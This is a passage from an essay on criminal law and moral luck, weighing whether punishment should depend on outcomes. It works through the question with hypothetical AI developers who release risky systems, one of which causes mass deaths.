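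The Court of Appeal held in 1993 that "risk" in the Act means only a possibility of danger. The Science Museum in London had failed to maintain its air-conditioning system properly, and inspectors found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in its cooling towers. The museum argued that prosecutors had to show that the bacteria had escaped to where the public could inhale them, but the court upheld its conviction. The prosecution did not have to show that the museum had been reckless. Under section 40, an employer that says it could not reasonably have done more has to prove it.

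Judges in England and Wales set fines for these offences under a guideline that took effect in February 2016. It works much like multiplying the likelihood of harm by its seriousness, although judges look up the answer in a table. Take a company with a turnover of at least £50 million and a high level of culpability. If its failure risked a death, the starting point for the fine is:

- £540,000 if the likelihood of harm was low
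- £1.1 million if it was medium
- £2.4 million if it was high.

Actual harm still matters, because the judge must consider moving to the next category if the company's failure caused a death. That could raise the starting point for the fine from £540,000 to £1.1 million, so a company whose failure kills nobody gets a discount of about half. The discount is larger if prosecutors would have charged a death as corporate manslaughter, because the starting point for a company of that size is then at least £5 million.

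The table's top level of seriousness includes the death of one person, and there is no higher level for mass deaths. Exposing many people to the danger is another reason to consider the next category. If the table multiplied likelihood by seriousness, a 1 in 100 chance of a thousand deaths would count as a thousand times worse than the same chance of one death.

Under the US Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a person commits "knowing endangerment" by breaking certain rules on hazardous waste while knowing that this puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison, or a $1 million fine for an organization. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act have similar offences, also with 15-year maximums. None of these offences requires anyone to be hurt, yet their maximum prison terms are longer than the eight-year federal maximum for involuntary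 manslaughter.

The higher penalty partly reflects a worse state of mind. To endanger someone knowingly, a person must be practically certain that they are causing danger, but they can still expect everybody to survive. A manager who sends a worker into a tank of toxic waste may know that the tank is dangerous and still believe that the worker will probably be fine. C thought that deaths were unlikely, so C did not knowingly kill anyone, but C may still have knowingly endangered people.

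### Drink-driving

Drink-driving law still punishes offenders far less when they harm no one. In England, a driver who is over the alcohol limit and gets home safely faces at most six months in prison, along with a fine and a driving ban, while one who kills someone by driving carelessly faces up to life in prison.

Part of that difference is punishment for the careless driving. Dangerous driving gives a cleaner comparison, because the conduct is the same whether or not anyone dies. The maximum sentence is two years if nobody is hurt, five years if someone is seriously injured and life if someone dies.

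The discount has also grown. Parliament set the maximum for causing death by dangerous driving at five years in 1991, then raised it to ten, to 14 and, in June 2022, to life. Over the same period it left the maximum for dangerous driving without injury at two years. The discount therefore rose from 60 percent in 1991 to 86 percent just before the last increase. Bereaved families campaigned for longer sentences after particular deaths, but near misses leave no bereaved families to campaign and often go unnoticed.

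Schulhofer found numerous American cases in which dangerous driving that killed someone led to a conviction for second-degree murder, and a few in which the driver got life imprisonment. He suggests that low penalties for recklessness that harms no one may even encourage harsh sentences when someone dies.

### Why the discounts differ

The table compares the maximum prison term when nobody gets hurt with the maximum when someone suffers the kind of harm the offender risked. A prosecutor could often add manslaughter or murder charges after a death, which would make some of the discounts larger.

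| Conduct | No harm | Harm | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless endangerment, New York | 364 days | 15 years | 93% |
| Reckless endangerment, Model Penal Code | 1 year | 10 years | 90% |
| Reckless endangerment, Maryland | 5 years | 10 years | 50% |
| Risking catastrophe, Pennsylvania | 7 years | 10 years | 30% |
| Knowing endangerment with hazardous waste, US | 15 years | 15 years | None |
| Breach of workplace safety duty, Britain | 2 years | 2 years | None |
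| Dangerous driving, England | 2 years | Life | At least as large as the 86% before 2022 |

Dangerous driving has one of the largest discounts in the table, even though researchers have measured its dangers for decades. This is strong evidence against one possible explanation, that legislators shrink the discount when they understand the risk well.

The breadth of the offence probably explains more. Reckless endangerment can cover a wide range of conduct, from firing a gun near a roommate to pouring mercury into a former colleague's car, to take two of Cahill's examples. A legislature setting a single maximum penalty for all of this may choose a low one. It can set a higher maximum for an offence that covers only hazardous waste or catastrophes, since fewer minor cases will fall under it.

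Who is likely to be convicted also matters, because far more voters can imagine themselves driving badly than filling a mine with cyanide. Businesses that handle dangerous materials have time to plan and money to hire engineers, so people may be less willing to excuse them than to excuse a driver who makes a bad decision late at night.

Finally, some harms are hard to trace. If a worker develops cancer twenty years after handling toxic waste, a prosecutor may never be able to prove which employer was responsible. A law that punished only proven harm would let most of those employers go unpunished, so legislators have a reason to punish the exposure itself. This seems to me the best explanation for environmental and workplace law, though it doesn't explain Pennsylvania's small discount, since the collapse of Pier 34 was easy to trace.

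An AI developer is more like the waste handler than the drunk driver, because it can plan its decision and the resulting harm may be hard to trace. But a 1 in 100 chance that an AI system will kill people is harder to test for than bacteria in a cooling tower or cyanide in a river, so a prosecutor might have to rely heavily on the developer's own estimate.

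## The argument that punishing by outcome rewards luck

Critics of the outcome discount think legislatures should abolish it everywhere. In their view, a judge who sentences A more severely than C is making their punishments depend on luck.

### Moral luck

If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that somebody pushed her, you will probably stop blaming her. This fits the control principle, the claim that we can blame people only for what was in their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) adds the corollary that we should not judge two people differently if they differ only in things outside their control. A would rely on the corollary, because it can't deny that it controlled the release but can point out that C had exactly as much control.

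In practice, people often ignore the control principle. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel drew attention to this in two 1970s articles, and Williams coined the phrase "moral luck", expecting it to sound like a contradiction in terms. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, describes a truck driver who has not had his brakes checked recently. If he never needs to brake suddenly, he will blame himself only slightly for neglecting the check. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. He was equally negligent in both cases, and he had no control over whether a child ran into the road.

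Nagel uses the term for any case in which we judge someone for something that depends largely on factors beyond their control. Three of his four kinds of luck matter here:

- **Outcome:** how a person's actions turn out, as with the truck driver.
- **Circumstance:** what situations a person faces. Someone who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 and lived there harmlessly might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed.
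- **Character:** what a person is like. People condemn the envious for their envy, though few of them chose it.

(The fourth is luck in the earlier causes of our choices, which is the old problem of free will.)

Nagel thinks that we ordinarily judge people both by outcomes and by the control principle, and that the conflict between the two may have no solution. He does not reject either one. Critics of the outcome discount, by contrast, think that the control principle is right and that the law should follow it.

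### The argument in steps

Their argument runs as follows:

1. What people deserve depends only on what they control.
2. Once someone has done the last thing needed to cause a harm, or to create a risk of it, they no longer control whether the harm happens.
3. So whether the harm happens cannot change what they deserve.
4. Courts should punish people in proportion to what they deserve.
5. So courts should not punish people more because the harm happened.

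Most of the debate is about whether desert depends only on control. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the link between desert and punishment can also be questioned. Someone could agree that A and C are equally blameworthy and still think a court has some other reason to punish A more.

The argument is easiest to accept when nobody knows who caused the harm. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan imagine twenty people who each fire a rifle at a victim to join a gang. Only one rifle contains a live round, and none of the twenty knows which. *Retributivism Refined*, Simons's largely friendly review of the book, finds it plausible that we should not care which of them killed the victim. A defender of lighter sentences for failed attempts would have to say that nineteen of them deserve less punishment, and that the police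 should examine the rifles to identify the twentieth.

Alexander and Ferzan also ask why good luck does not reduce blame. If an unexpectedly bad result makes a person more blameworthy, an unexpectedly good one should presumably make them less so. Yet if C's system happened to prevent an epidemic that C had never thought about, few people would say that this made C's decision to risk mass deaths less reckless.

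### Looking for a reason to punish by results

The control principle is about what offenders deserve, and a legislature could have other reasons for the discount. Schulhofer therefore examined each possible justification, including retaliation, retribution, deterrence, juries' reluctance to convict, economy in the use of punishment, and the offender's dangerousness.

Retaliation best explains why attempts get lighter sentences than completed crimes. English law once required actual damage before there could be a crime, and the ancient penalty for mayhem was to maim the offender in the same way as the victim. Schulhofer quotes Glanville Williams's view that only "a crude retaliation theory" explains the difference. Legislators have kept the lighter sentences even though judges, scholars and the drafters of modern codes have rejected retaliation as a purpose of criminal law, and a few state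 constitutions forbid it.

Schulhofer also found that the emphasis on results had distorted other parts of the law. Many appeal courts overturned homicide convictions for reasons close to the victim's own carelessness, which is not supposed to excuse the person who killed them. In 1939, a Florida court declared that a dead pedestrian had been responsible for taking care when crossing the highway. Schulhofer attributed much of this confusion to judges who rejected a principle of retaliation in theory and were unwilling to apply it in practice.

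Kadish compares the outcome discount to an imaginary law under which any crime committed on the night of a half-moon carries at most half the usual punishment. Such a law would do nothing to prevent crime, and no moral principle connects guilt with the phases of the moon. Kadish thinks the outcome discount has the same two faults. The father who stabbed his son, for instance, became neither more dangerous nor guiltier when the son died.

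The half-moon has nothing to do with the crime, however, whereas the father did cause his son's death. Defenders of the discount think that causing a death should affect the punishment. Kadish needs the control principle to show that it shouldn't, so the half-moon example illustrates an arbitrary discount without proving that the actual discount is arbitrary.

Kadish considers an argument, which he credits to the philosopher David Lewis, that the discount could be fair even if it depends on luck, because it works like a lottery. Every offender in effect draws a straw, and those who succeed draw the short one and get the heavier sentence. Nobody rigged the draw, so on this argument the law has treated all offenders alike, including A and C, who took the same gamble on the same terms even though only A lost.

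Kadish replies that a child who gets two smacks when his sister got one for the same thing would not feel better if he learned that his parents had tossed a coin. A fair draw gives everyone the same chance of a lighter sentence, but losing it doesn't make anyone more deserving of a heavy one. Lotteries make sense for things that people have no particular claim to, like a raffle prize, but Kadish thinks that punishment should depend on what each offender did.

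### Codes that ignore results

To remove the discount for failed attempts, Feinberg proposes a single offence called "Wrongful Homicidal Behavior" in *Equal Punishment for Failed Attempts* (1995). It would cover killing someone, trying to kill someone and blameworthily creating an unreasonable risk of killing someone, whether or not the offender was aware of the risk. Legislators could divide the offence into degrees by motive, premeditation or level of fault, but not by luck, such as whether a would-be murderer missed because a mosquito landed on his nose as he pulled the trigger, which is one of Feinberg's examples.

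A, B and C would all be guilty of this offence in the same degree. A poisoner whose victim survived would presumably be guilty in a higher degree than A, because the poisoner meant to kill. Under the Model Penal Code, by contrast, A could face a longer sentence than the poisoner.

Feinberg suspects that many people support the discount because they confuse criminal law with tort law, under which victims sue for compensation. Someone who breaks ten plates in a shop owes more than someone who breaks one, even if both were equally clumsy. People then say a criminal must "pay" for a death, as if a prison sentence were compensation. Feinberg would leave compensation to tort law, so A would still owe the victims' families an enormous amount and C would owe nothing, even if both served the same sentence.

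Alexander and Ferzan would go further and have only one crime. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, their code would replace separate offences such as murder and robbery with a general finding that someone created an unjustifiable risk. A person would be guilty if their reasons clearly did not justify the risks they believed they were imposing on others. Even intentional killing would fall under this rule, because it imposes a very high risk, usually for a very bad reason.

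This proposal would settle whether a court may punish C at all, as well as how severely. Ferzan and Alexander (2011), in *Results don't Matter*, argue that choosing to risk harm to others for insufficient reasons is necessary and sufficient for blame and punishment. If that choice is sufficient, C is punishable even though no harm occurred. Kadish's argument, by contrast, shows at most that A and C deserve the same punishment, and a legislature could satisfy that by punishing neither.

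Scholars disagree about how much Alexander and Ferzan rely on the control principle. Alec Walen reads them as assuming that people control their choices but do not have the same control over what happens once they have unleashed a risk. Lamond, in *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, says they instead find the case for counting results unproven and think that results create insoluble problems in doctrines such as causation. If Lamond is right, Alexander and Ferzan's proposal could survive even if the control principle were false.

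### Does the control principle prove too much?

One objection is that people often have control over outcomes, even if it is incomplete. Lamond agrees with this point, which he finds in the work of two legal philosophers, Andrew Simester and Michael Moore (who defends the discount). A gunman can't be sure his gun won't jam, but his victim would be alive if he had not fired. That seems to be enough control to hold him responsible for the death.

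A had less control than the gunman in one way, since it could not have reliably caused mass deaths even if it had wanted to. But it could have prevented them with certainty by not releasing the system, so it seems reasonable to hold A responsible for the deaths. It is less clear that A deserves a longer sentence than C, which had just as much control and used it in the same way.

Simester thinks a killer is culpable *for more* than someone who tries and fails, but is not *more culpable*, because the degree of blame depends on how badly the person responded to the reasons against acting. On his view, a court could convict A of manslaughter and C of endangerment, and give them the same sentence unless it had a reason other than blame to sentence them differently. Legislators could therefore keep result crimes and still abolish the discount.

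Lamond is not persuaded that blame works like this. In one of Simester's examples, Jane sends roses to cheer up Keith, but the florist delivers them to the wrong address. Simester thinks Jane deserves as much praise as if she had succeeded. Lamond agrees that her attempt is equally praiseworthy either way, but thinks that if she had cheered Keith up, there might have been more to praise than the attempt.

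A deeper objection is that luck also affects whether someone takes a risk at all. Suppose a developer, D, would have released the same system on the same day if a flood hadn't destroyed its computers a week earlier. D took no risk, and no court would punish it. But D had no more control over the flood than A had over its users. If luck can't make A more blameworthy than C, it is unclear how it can make C more blameworthy than D.

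Character can also depend on luck. C's executives may have been reckless because of how their parents raised them. Nagel thinks that if we set aside everything that depends on luck, what remains for us to judge shrinks to "an extensionless point". The control principle would then excuse everyone, including murderers.

Kadish answers that luck before a choice is different from luck after it. C might never have had the chance to release a dangerous system if its computers had flooded, but it did have the chance, and we blame it for choosing to release the system. A's catastrophe came after A had made the same choice. This rule is workable because a court can punish people for what they decide and ignore what happens afterwards. But it narrows the control principle without explaining why luck can affect punishment before the choice but not after it.

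The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, by contrast, accepts that D is as blameworthy as C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes what a person is responsible for (the scope of responsibility) from how responsible they are (its degree). On this view, A is responsible for deaths, C for a reckless release and D for nothing, but all three are responsible to the same degree because D would freely have done the same thing given the chance.

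This is consistent, but it makes almost everyone guilty of things they never did. The encyclopedia lists several objections, including that there may be no fact about what a person would freely have done. Another is Hanna's example of Jenny, who grows up in a peaceful utopia and so never develops the traits she would need to resist a tyrant. Jenny would have collaborated with the Nazis if she had lived under them, yet she seems less culpable than someone who did.

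Zimmerman's view is also a problem for critics of the discount. They presumably would not want courts to punish D for a release that never happened, so they must say that punishment requires something besides blame, such as an act. Defenders of the discount can then ask why causing harm should not affect punishment too.

Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, try to explain our reactions without giving up the control principle. They describe two drunk drivers, Arnold and Brian, who both go through a red light. Arnold gets home safely and Brian kills a pedestrian. Enoch and Marmor suggest several reasons why people might think that Brian is worse when he isn't:

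- What happened on Brian's drive was worse, in the way that one earthquake is worse than another, but this does not make Brian himself more blameworthy.
- A fatal accident is some evidence that the driver was more reckless.
- A court may have reasons to punish Brian more that have nothing to do with blame, such as deterrence.

They also use the point about evidence to explain luck in circumstances. They would say that we blame D less than C largely because we can never be sure that D would have gone through with the release. As for character, they think we can regret a trait without blaming anyone for it. If a friend is always late and you learn that she has tried everything to change, you may stop making plans with her, but you will probably blame her less.

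The point about evidence could matter a great deal in a real trial. Suppose a court thinks a developer is equally likely to have privately put the risk at 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, and assumes that the developer's estimate was accurate. A catastrophe would raise the probability that the developer believed the higher figure from 50 percent to about 91 percent, while the absence of one would lower it only to about 48 percent. In the example, A and C both estimated the risk at 1 in 100, but a court without documents showing this might have good reason to think worse of A than of C.

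Enoch and Marmor assume the control principle without proving it, and argue that nobody has given a strong enough reason to abandon it. They also accept that courts may sometimes be right to punish equally blameworthy people differently. So even if they are right about moral luck, it follows only that A and C are equally to blame, and critics still need to show that the sentences should be equal.

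### Levelling up and levelling down

If the law punished A and C equally, as the critics want, at least one of their sentences would have to change. Feinberg gives the example of a country where murderers serve 40 years and attempted murderers 10. It could level up by giving both 40 years, level down by giving both 10, or give both 25. Feinberg says his argument supports none of these options over the others, and Kadish likewise says he is not asking for longer sentences for attempts.

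For low-probability risks, the choice makes an enormous difference to how much punishment the law imposes. Take the Model Penal Code's maximum of ten years for manslaughter and one year for reckless endangerment. Imagine that a hundred developers each take a 1 in 100 risk and exactly one causes a catastrophe. If courts give one executive at each company the maximum, the totals are:

| Policy | Sentence after a catastrophe | Sentence if nothing happens | Total for 100 executives |
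|---|---|---|---|
| Present discount | 10 years | 1 year | 109 years |
| Levelling up | 10 years | 10 years | 1,000 years |
| Levelling down | 1 year | 1 year | 100 years |
| Halfway | 5.5 years | 5.5 years | 550 years |

A legislature that wanted to give everyone the same sentence without imposing more punishment overall would have to set it at about 1.09 years. That is close to the present sentence for harmless cases, because they are so much more common than catastrophes. Giving everyone the sentence for catastrophes would impose roughly nine times as much punishment as keeping the present discount.

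But levelling down would mean that an executive whose recklessness killed thousands could be free after a year. Many people would find that outrageous, whatever philosophers said about luck. Feinberg thought that perhaps a small majority of legal theorists agreed with him, but he admitted that almost every penal code did not. He replied that which rule is more rational is a separate question from which rule people accept and which one a legislature should adopt. Kadish considered the discount irrational but warned against forcing radical reforms on a public that disagrees, partly because people's beliefs about harm may support other moral beliefs worth keeping.

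A judge therefore can't use the argument about luck to work out how long C's sentence should be. Someone who wants to level up needs a further reason, such as deterrence, and someone who wants to level down needs to explain why a year is enough for A.

### Training, internal use and release

If the crime is taking the risk, the law also needs to define when a developer has taken it. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2012), in *The Locus of Culpability*, argue that a person commits the crime only by unleashing an unjustifiable risk that they can no longer completely control. Earlier steps do not count, however firm the person's intentions. Simons considers this rule dangerously close to absurd. He gives the example of a man who creeps up behind his victim, points a loaded gun and runs away when he hears a police siren. Under the rule, the man has committed no crime if he believed that the gun posed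 no danger until he pulled the trigger.

The rule would often protect an AI developer during training. Suppose a developer trains a system on isolated computers and is certain that it can't harm anyone until release. Even if the developer's board has already voted for a reckless release, the developer has committed no crime because it can still change its mind.

The rule becomes stricter once the developer has doubts. Simons points out that a man who carries a loaded gun and realizes he could drop it has already taken a small risk with other people's lives. Similarly, a developer might think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its system will escape during training and kill people. It would impose that risk as soon as training began, and would be guilty then if its reasons were not good enough. It would be less culpable than C, who released a system with a risk a hundred times as high.

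Internal use is harder to classify. A company might let its engineers use a system for months before selling it and argue that it could switch the system off at any time. But Alexander and Ferzan require a person to be able to control the risk "through exercise of reason and will alone". A switch that works only if an alarm sounds and an engineer responds in time does not meet that standard. If the company believes that these safeguards could fail, it has already let a risk loose, even though no customer has used the system.

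The form of release also affects how much risk a developer imposes. A developer that publishes a system for anyone to download can't take it back, so it gives up control over all the remaining risk at once. A developer that runs the system on its own computers can withdraw it later, so it imposes less risk at release if it expects to notice most problems in time. But it also has to keep deciding whether to leave the system running.

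Those later decisions could make B more culpable than C, even though they were equally culpable when they released their systems. Suppose the incident convinces B that the chance of mass deaths is 1 in 20, and B keeps the system running anyway. B has then knowingly taken a larger risk than C ever did. Critics of the discount can support punishing B more severely for this without punishing it for bad luck, because B controlled how it responded to the incident.

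### What the developer knew, and why it went ahead

Alexander and Ferzan would punish only people who were aware of the risk they were taking. C meets this requirement because it estimated the risk before releasing the system. A developer that never considered the danger would be innocent even if the danger was obvious, which might tempt companies not to look for risks. Feinberg's offence would cover such a developer, since it includes unreasonable risks that the offender did not notice. Simons also thinks the awareness requirement is too demanding.

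A developer is more culpable if it deliberately avoids finding out how risky its system is. Simons discusses a drug courier who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that his suitcase contains drugs and doesn't look, because he wants to stay in the gang and keep earning money. Simons argues that this bad reason can make him roughly as culpable as a courier who is 90 percent sure. A company that skipped a safety test because it feared a result that would delay its launch could be similarly culpable, even if it thought the risk was low.

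Awareness of the risk is not enough for guilt, because the developer may have had a good reason to take it. Alexander and Ferzan would have the jury weigh the risks as the developer estimated them against the benefits it was pursuing, discounted by how likely it thought those benefits were. Suppose a developer believed its system had a 1 in 100 chance of killing 100,000 people and a 1 in 2 chance of producing a medicine that saved 10,000 lives. The expected loss is 1,000 lives and the expected gain is 5,000. If only the number of lives mattered, the release would be justified and the developer would be innocent even if 100,000 people died.

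If the developer thought the medicine had only a 1 in 20 chance of working, the expected gain would be 500 lives. The release would then be unjustified, and the developer would be guilty even if nobody died.

Alexander and Ferzan count benefits in a way that is generous to developers. Under their sample jury instruction, a person's reasons include any justification they knew about, even if it did not motivate them. A company that released its system purely for revenue could still cite the medicine as a justification. The probabilities are also the developer's own, so sincere optimism would help its defence. If two companies released identical systems, only the one that had estimated the risk more accurately might be guilty.

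Simons doubts a jury could do this weighing consistently, because the sample instruction doesn't tell jurors which reasons are good ones. He also thinks adding up risks and benefits leaves out who bears the risk and whether they would accept it. Careful driving endangers pedestrians slightly, but most would probably accept that risk, even if the driver's reason for going out was trivial. A developer could argue that people would also accept some risk in exchange for new medicines. But such consent is much less plausible for a 1 in 100 chance of mass deaths than for the tiny risks of careful driving, especially if the people in danger never had a say.

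## The argument that causing harm deserves more punishment

Defenders of the discount agree that A deserves more punishment because A killed people. But they disagree about why the deaths should count, and their reasons lead to different treatment of B and C.

### Moore on guilt and control

Moore thinks culpability is enough to justify punishing someone, and that wrongdoing, by which he means actually causing the harm, justifies punishing them more. A, B and C are all culpable, so his view would allow punishing all three while punishing A the most.

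Moore also attacks the control principle, in an argument that *Control and Desert* (Christopher, 1994) describes and criticizes. Like Nagel, Moore argues that the principle would excuse everyone. A gunman doesn't control the gust of wind that moves his bullet, but he doesn't control everything that happens before the shot either. He might see a ghost just as he is about to pull the trigger, and lose his nerve. He might never form the intention to kill, because a sneezing fit interrupts him each time he is about to form it. Moore concludes that we must mean something looser by "control", and that in this looser sense the gunman controls the bullet and the death.

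Christopher objects that this would abolish the crime of attempt. If a gunman controls where his bullet goes, he also controlled it when it missed, so he must have meant to miss. He would then be innocent of attempted murder, while someone the police caught loading a gun could still be guilty of it.

This objection seems hasty, because people can control something and still get it wrong. In *Closing the Gap*, Ripstein (2008) cites Tony Honoré's example of a golfer who can sink a nine-foot putt but misses on one occasion. Nobody would infer that the golfer wanted to miss. Kadish gives the better reply to Moore, which is that luck after a choice differs from luck before it.

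Moore himself puts more weight on how people feel. Gardner (2012), in *Wrongdoing by Results*, quotes his claim that we feel guiltier when we have caused a harm we "either tried to cause, or unreasonably risked" than when we did the same thing and caused no harm. Moore infers that we really are guiltier. Because he includes risk, his argument extends to A and C. A's chief executive would presumably feel terrible for life, while C's might feel only a moment of horror on reading about A.

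Gardner agrees with Moore that results matter morally, but he thinks this argument is circular. Feeling guiltier is a sign of being guiltier only if the feeling is appropriate, and it is appropriate only if we are guiltier, which is what Moore set out to show. Emotions can also outlast the beliefs behind them. Gardner, who grew up in Glasgow in the 1970s, says he might feel a flicker of unease at seeing two men embrace even though he believes there is nothing wrong with it.

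*Modal Retributivism* (Dillof, 2011) summarizes Moore's other evidence of the same kind. We resent successful wrongdoers more than unsuccessful ones. We want our choices to be sensible, but we also want them to turn out well. And we think we are obliged to do things, not just to try to do them. If you promised to collect a friend from the airport and traffic kept you from getting there, you haven't kept your promise.

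These attitudes make the discount look less like an isolated mistake, but critics can explain most of them without accepting the discount. You might owe your stranded friend an apology and a taxi fare, but the fare is closer to compensation than to punishment, and owing them doesn't make you a worse person than someone who left home at the same time and found the road clear.

Gardner prefers to argue that if we had no moral reason to avoid killing people, we would have no reason to try to avoid it either. On his view, anyone who ignores results when judging people should therefore ignore their intentions too. Critics can accept that the release was reckless because it could have killed people. But A and C had the same reason not to release their systems, and they disregarded it to the same extent. Results can therefore matter to what a developer should do without affecting how much blame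 it deserves for failing to do it.

### Duff on relief

Duff thinks a completed attack is a different wrong from a failed one. If one person shoots a neighbour dead and another shoots and misses, only the first has killed, so a court that gave both the same verdict would misdescribe what they did. This supports separate crimes of murder and attempted murder, but it doesn't yet support different sentences.

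Duff appeals to relief to argue that completed crimes deserve more punishment than failed attempts. Abdul Aziz (2002) develops the idea in *Punishment as Response to Harm*. When we hear that X killed Y, we feel shock and sorrow. When we hear that X tried to kill Y and failed, we are relieved, and X still has a chance to repent without a death on his conscience. She sees the criminal justice system as society's way of responding to wrongs, so she thinks sentences should reflect this difference. She adopts Duff's phrase for the lighter punishment of failed attempts, a "general discount for failure".

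The obvious objection is that we feel relief for the victim's sake. If a falling branch had narrowly missed Y, we would be just as relieved, but we would not think any better of whoever neglected the tree. In *Harm Matters*, Lippke, who also defends the discount, suspects that such reactions may be irrational. He asks how sentencing the two offenders differently would serve any proper aim of punishment.

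Even people who accept Duff's argument can't use it to calculate a sentence. Dillof notes that Duff gives little guidance about how much less punishment a failed attempt deserves. A one-month reduction might express relief as clearly as a ten-year reduction.

### Katz's poisoners

In *Why the Successful Assassin is More Wicked than the Unsuccessful One*, Katz (2000) takes up Kadish's challenge. He tries to show that successful criminals deserve more punishment than unsuccessful ones, without relying on deterrence or any other benefit of punishment.

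Katz first considers cases in which people already seem to accept that luck matters. Frederick Banting won a Nobel Prize for discovering insulin, although one critic thought his experiments were wrongly conceived, executed and interpreted. More careful scientists who happened not to find it got nothing. If luck can increase praise, perhaps it can also increase blame. But Katz concedes that critics could say praise works differently from blame, and that arguments from our intuitions about luck have persuaded few of them.

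He therefore tries an argument that doesn't depend on those intuitions. It compares three poisoners:

1. Michael poisons five people, intending to kill them, and they die.
2. Larry poisons five people, intending to kill them. He then changes his mind and saves them by killing a bystander and giving them his organs.
3. Stephen poisons five people, intending to kill them, but the dose is too weak and they survive.

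Stephen is less wicked than Larry, who murdered someone in addition to poisoning five people. Larry is no more wicked than Michael, because Larry killed one person and Michael killed five. So Stephen is less wicked than Michael, even though they differ only in the strength of their poison.

A critic will reject the comparison between Larry and Michael because, on the view that attempts are as bad as completed crimes, Larry has done the equivalent of six murders and Michael has done five. Katz replies with a fourth poisoner, Larry Jr., who plans from the start to poison the five and then save them with the bystander's organs. Larry Jr. never intends to kill more than one person, so even the critic should think him less wicked than Michael. Larry does exactly what Larry Jr. does, except that he decides on the rescue a few seconds after giving the poison instead of a few seconds before. Katz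 doubts that those seconds could make an enormous difference to how wicked Larry is.

Critics have a good reason to think they could. When Larry gave the poison, he meant five people to die, while Larry Jr. meant them to live. Alexander and Ferzan think that is the moment that counts. Katz anticipates this reply and answers that blame grows gradually from the first thought of murder to the last chance to prevent it. But Alexander and Ferzan deny this, so his argument seems unlikely to convince anyone who agrees with them.

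One could adapt the argument to A and C by imagining a developer who stops a catastrophe by murdering an innocent technician. Comparing that developer to A would be just as disputable.

Katz also concedes that his conclusion has exceptions. Suppose Larry tries to kill the bystander and fails, and the five then die. Larry is guilty of five murders and one attempted murder. If he had succeeded, he would have been guilty of one murder and five attempted murders, so failing leaves him guilty of more than succeeding would have.

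### Can an attempt deserve more than a murder?

Christopher (2004), in *Does Attempted Murder Deserve Greater Punishment than Murder?*, reports Robinson's complaint that Katz's cases are too bizarre to tell us much, and uses a real case instead. In Indiana, a man called Smith stabbed his uncle twice in the chest. When his uncle collapsed, Smith began to weep, threw down the knife and drove him to hospital, where the uncle recovered. An appeal court held in 1980 that Smith could not claim to have abandoned the crime, because he had already done serious harm.

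A second Smith does the same thing but walks away and lets his uncle die. He is more blameworthy than the first because he chose not to help, so the difference between them is not a matter of luck. Christopher points out that many American states require a person who has put someone in danger to try to prevent the harm. The second Smith therefore committed a further wrong by leaving. In this case, at least, a critic can agree that the murderer deserves more punishment than the attempted murderer.

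This supports the discount only in some cases, as Christopher admits. It doesn't apply to two gunmen who both walk away, one after killing his victim and the other after missing. But he also uses the duty to help to challenge the critics. Suppose the first Smith's uncle had died despite the drive to hospital, while another attacker left his victim to bleed and a passer-by saved the victim. If results don't matter, the second attacker deserves more punishment, even though he is guilty only of attempted murder. Christopher thinks this might change the minds of less committed critics.

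The implication sounds absurd mainly when we name the crimes without saying what each man did next. Many people would think worse of the attacker who left his victim to die, even if they would hesitate to give him the longer sentence.

Suppose, in the same example, that A noticed the first signs of trouble and shut its system down within an hour, but people died anyway, while B ignored its incident for months and nothing worse happened. Critics could hold that B deserves a heavier sentence than A. A defender like Moore would have to weigh B's additional culpability against the deaths A caused, and it isn't clear how many months of ignoring a warning are as bad as one death.

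### Davis on unfair advantage

The philosopher Michael Davis argued in 1986 that a punishment should match the unfair advantage a criminal takes over people who obey the law. To compare crimes, he imagined the government auctioning a limited number of licences to commit each one. Higher bids for a licence would indicate a greater advantage, and so a heavier deserved punishment. A licence to commit murder would presumably sell for more than a licence for failed attempts only.

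This argument has some appeal in the case of a contract killer, who gets paid for success. It works badly for reckless developers, because A gained nothing from the deaths. A and C saved the same money by releasing their systems early, and C has probably earned more since because it still has customers. If a court measured advantage by what each developer gained, C might deserve the heavier sentence.

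Davis could reply that a licence covering accidental deaths would still cost more than one covering only harmless risks. A cautious developer would pay extra in case something went wrong. But the extra price would mostly reflect the punishment that the developer wanted to avoid, so a legislature couldn't use it to decide how severe that punishment should be.

Ripstein has a different objection to a related theory by Herbert Morris. He argues that the victim of a theft should get back whatever the thief gained, but that this gain is a matter between the two of them and is not what the thief did wrong under the law.

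### Ripstein and Zipursky on completed wrongs

Most of these arguments are about whether the law gives offenders what they deserve. Ripstein thinks the puzzle about luck comes from starting with what offenders deserve. In his view, the state punishes people to uphold its authority to say which means they may use to get what they want, not to match suffering to wickedness or to reduce crime.

Someone who slips into your house while you are away, naps in your bed and leaves no trace has done no harm, but they have committed a complete crime because they used your house without permission. An attempt, by contrast, is a defective version of a crime. Ripstein thinks it should get only part of the punishment because it is only part of the crime. He does not say how large that part should be, though he mentions that Canadian law sets it at half.

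The theory fits burglary better than manslaughter. For Ripstein, a criminal knowingly uses forbidden means, like someone who kills a rival to get his job. A did not use anybody's death to achieve anything, so it is hard to see how A committed a completed crime of this kind, or how C committed a defective version of it. Ripstein similarly says that in tort law, a careless act that injures no one is not an incomplete injury, because everyone still has what was theirs.

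C might still be guilty under a different law. Ripstein also counts someone who markets a prohibited product as using forbidden means. If a legislature had banned the release of AI systems above a certain level of risk, C would have completed that crime on the day of release, so the reduced punishment for incomplete crimes would not apply.

Zipursky (2008), in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*, separates two things we might mean by blame. One is how much fault a person's conduct shows, and the other is whether a bad event was something the person did. Suppose Paul carelessly puts your special ceramic bowl in the dishwasher. If a power cut saves the bowl, he has been just as careless as if it had broken, but you can't blame him for breaking it. Likewise, C showed as much fault as A, but only A killed people.

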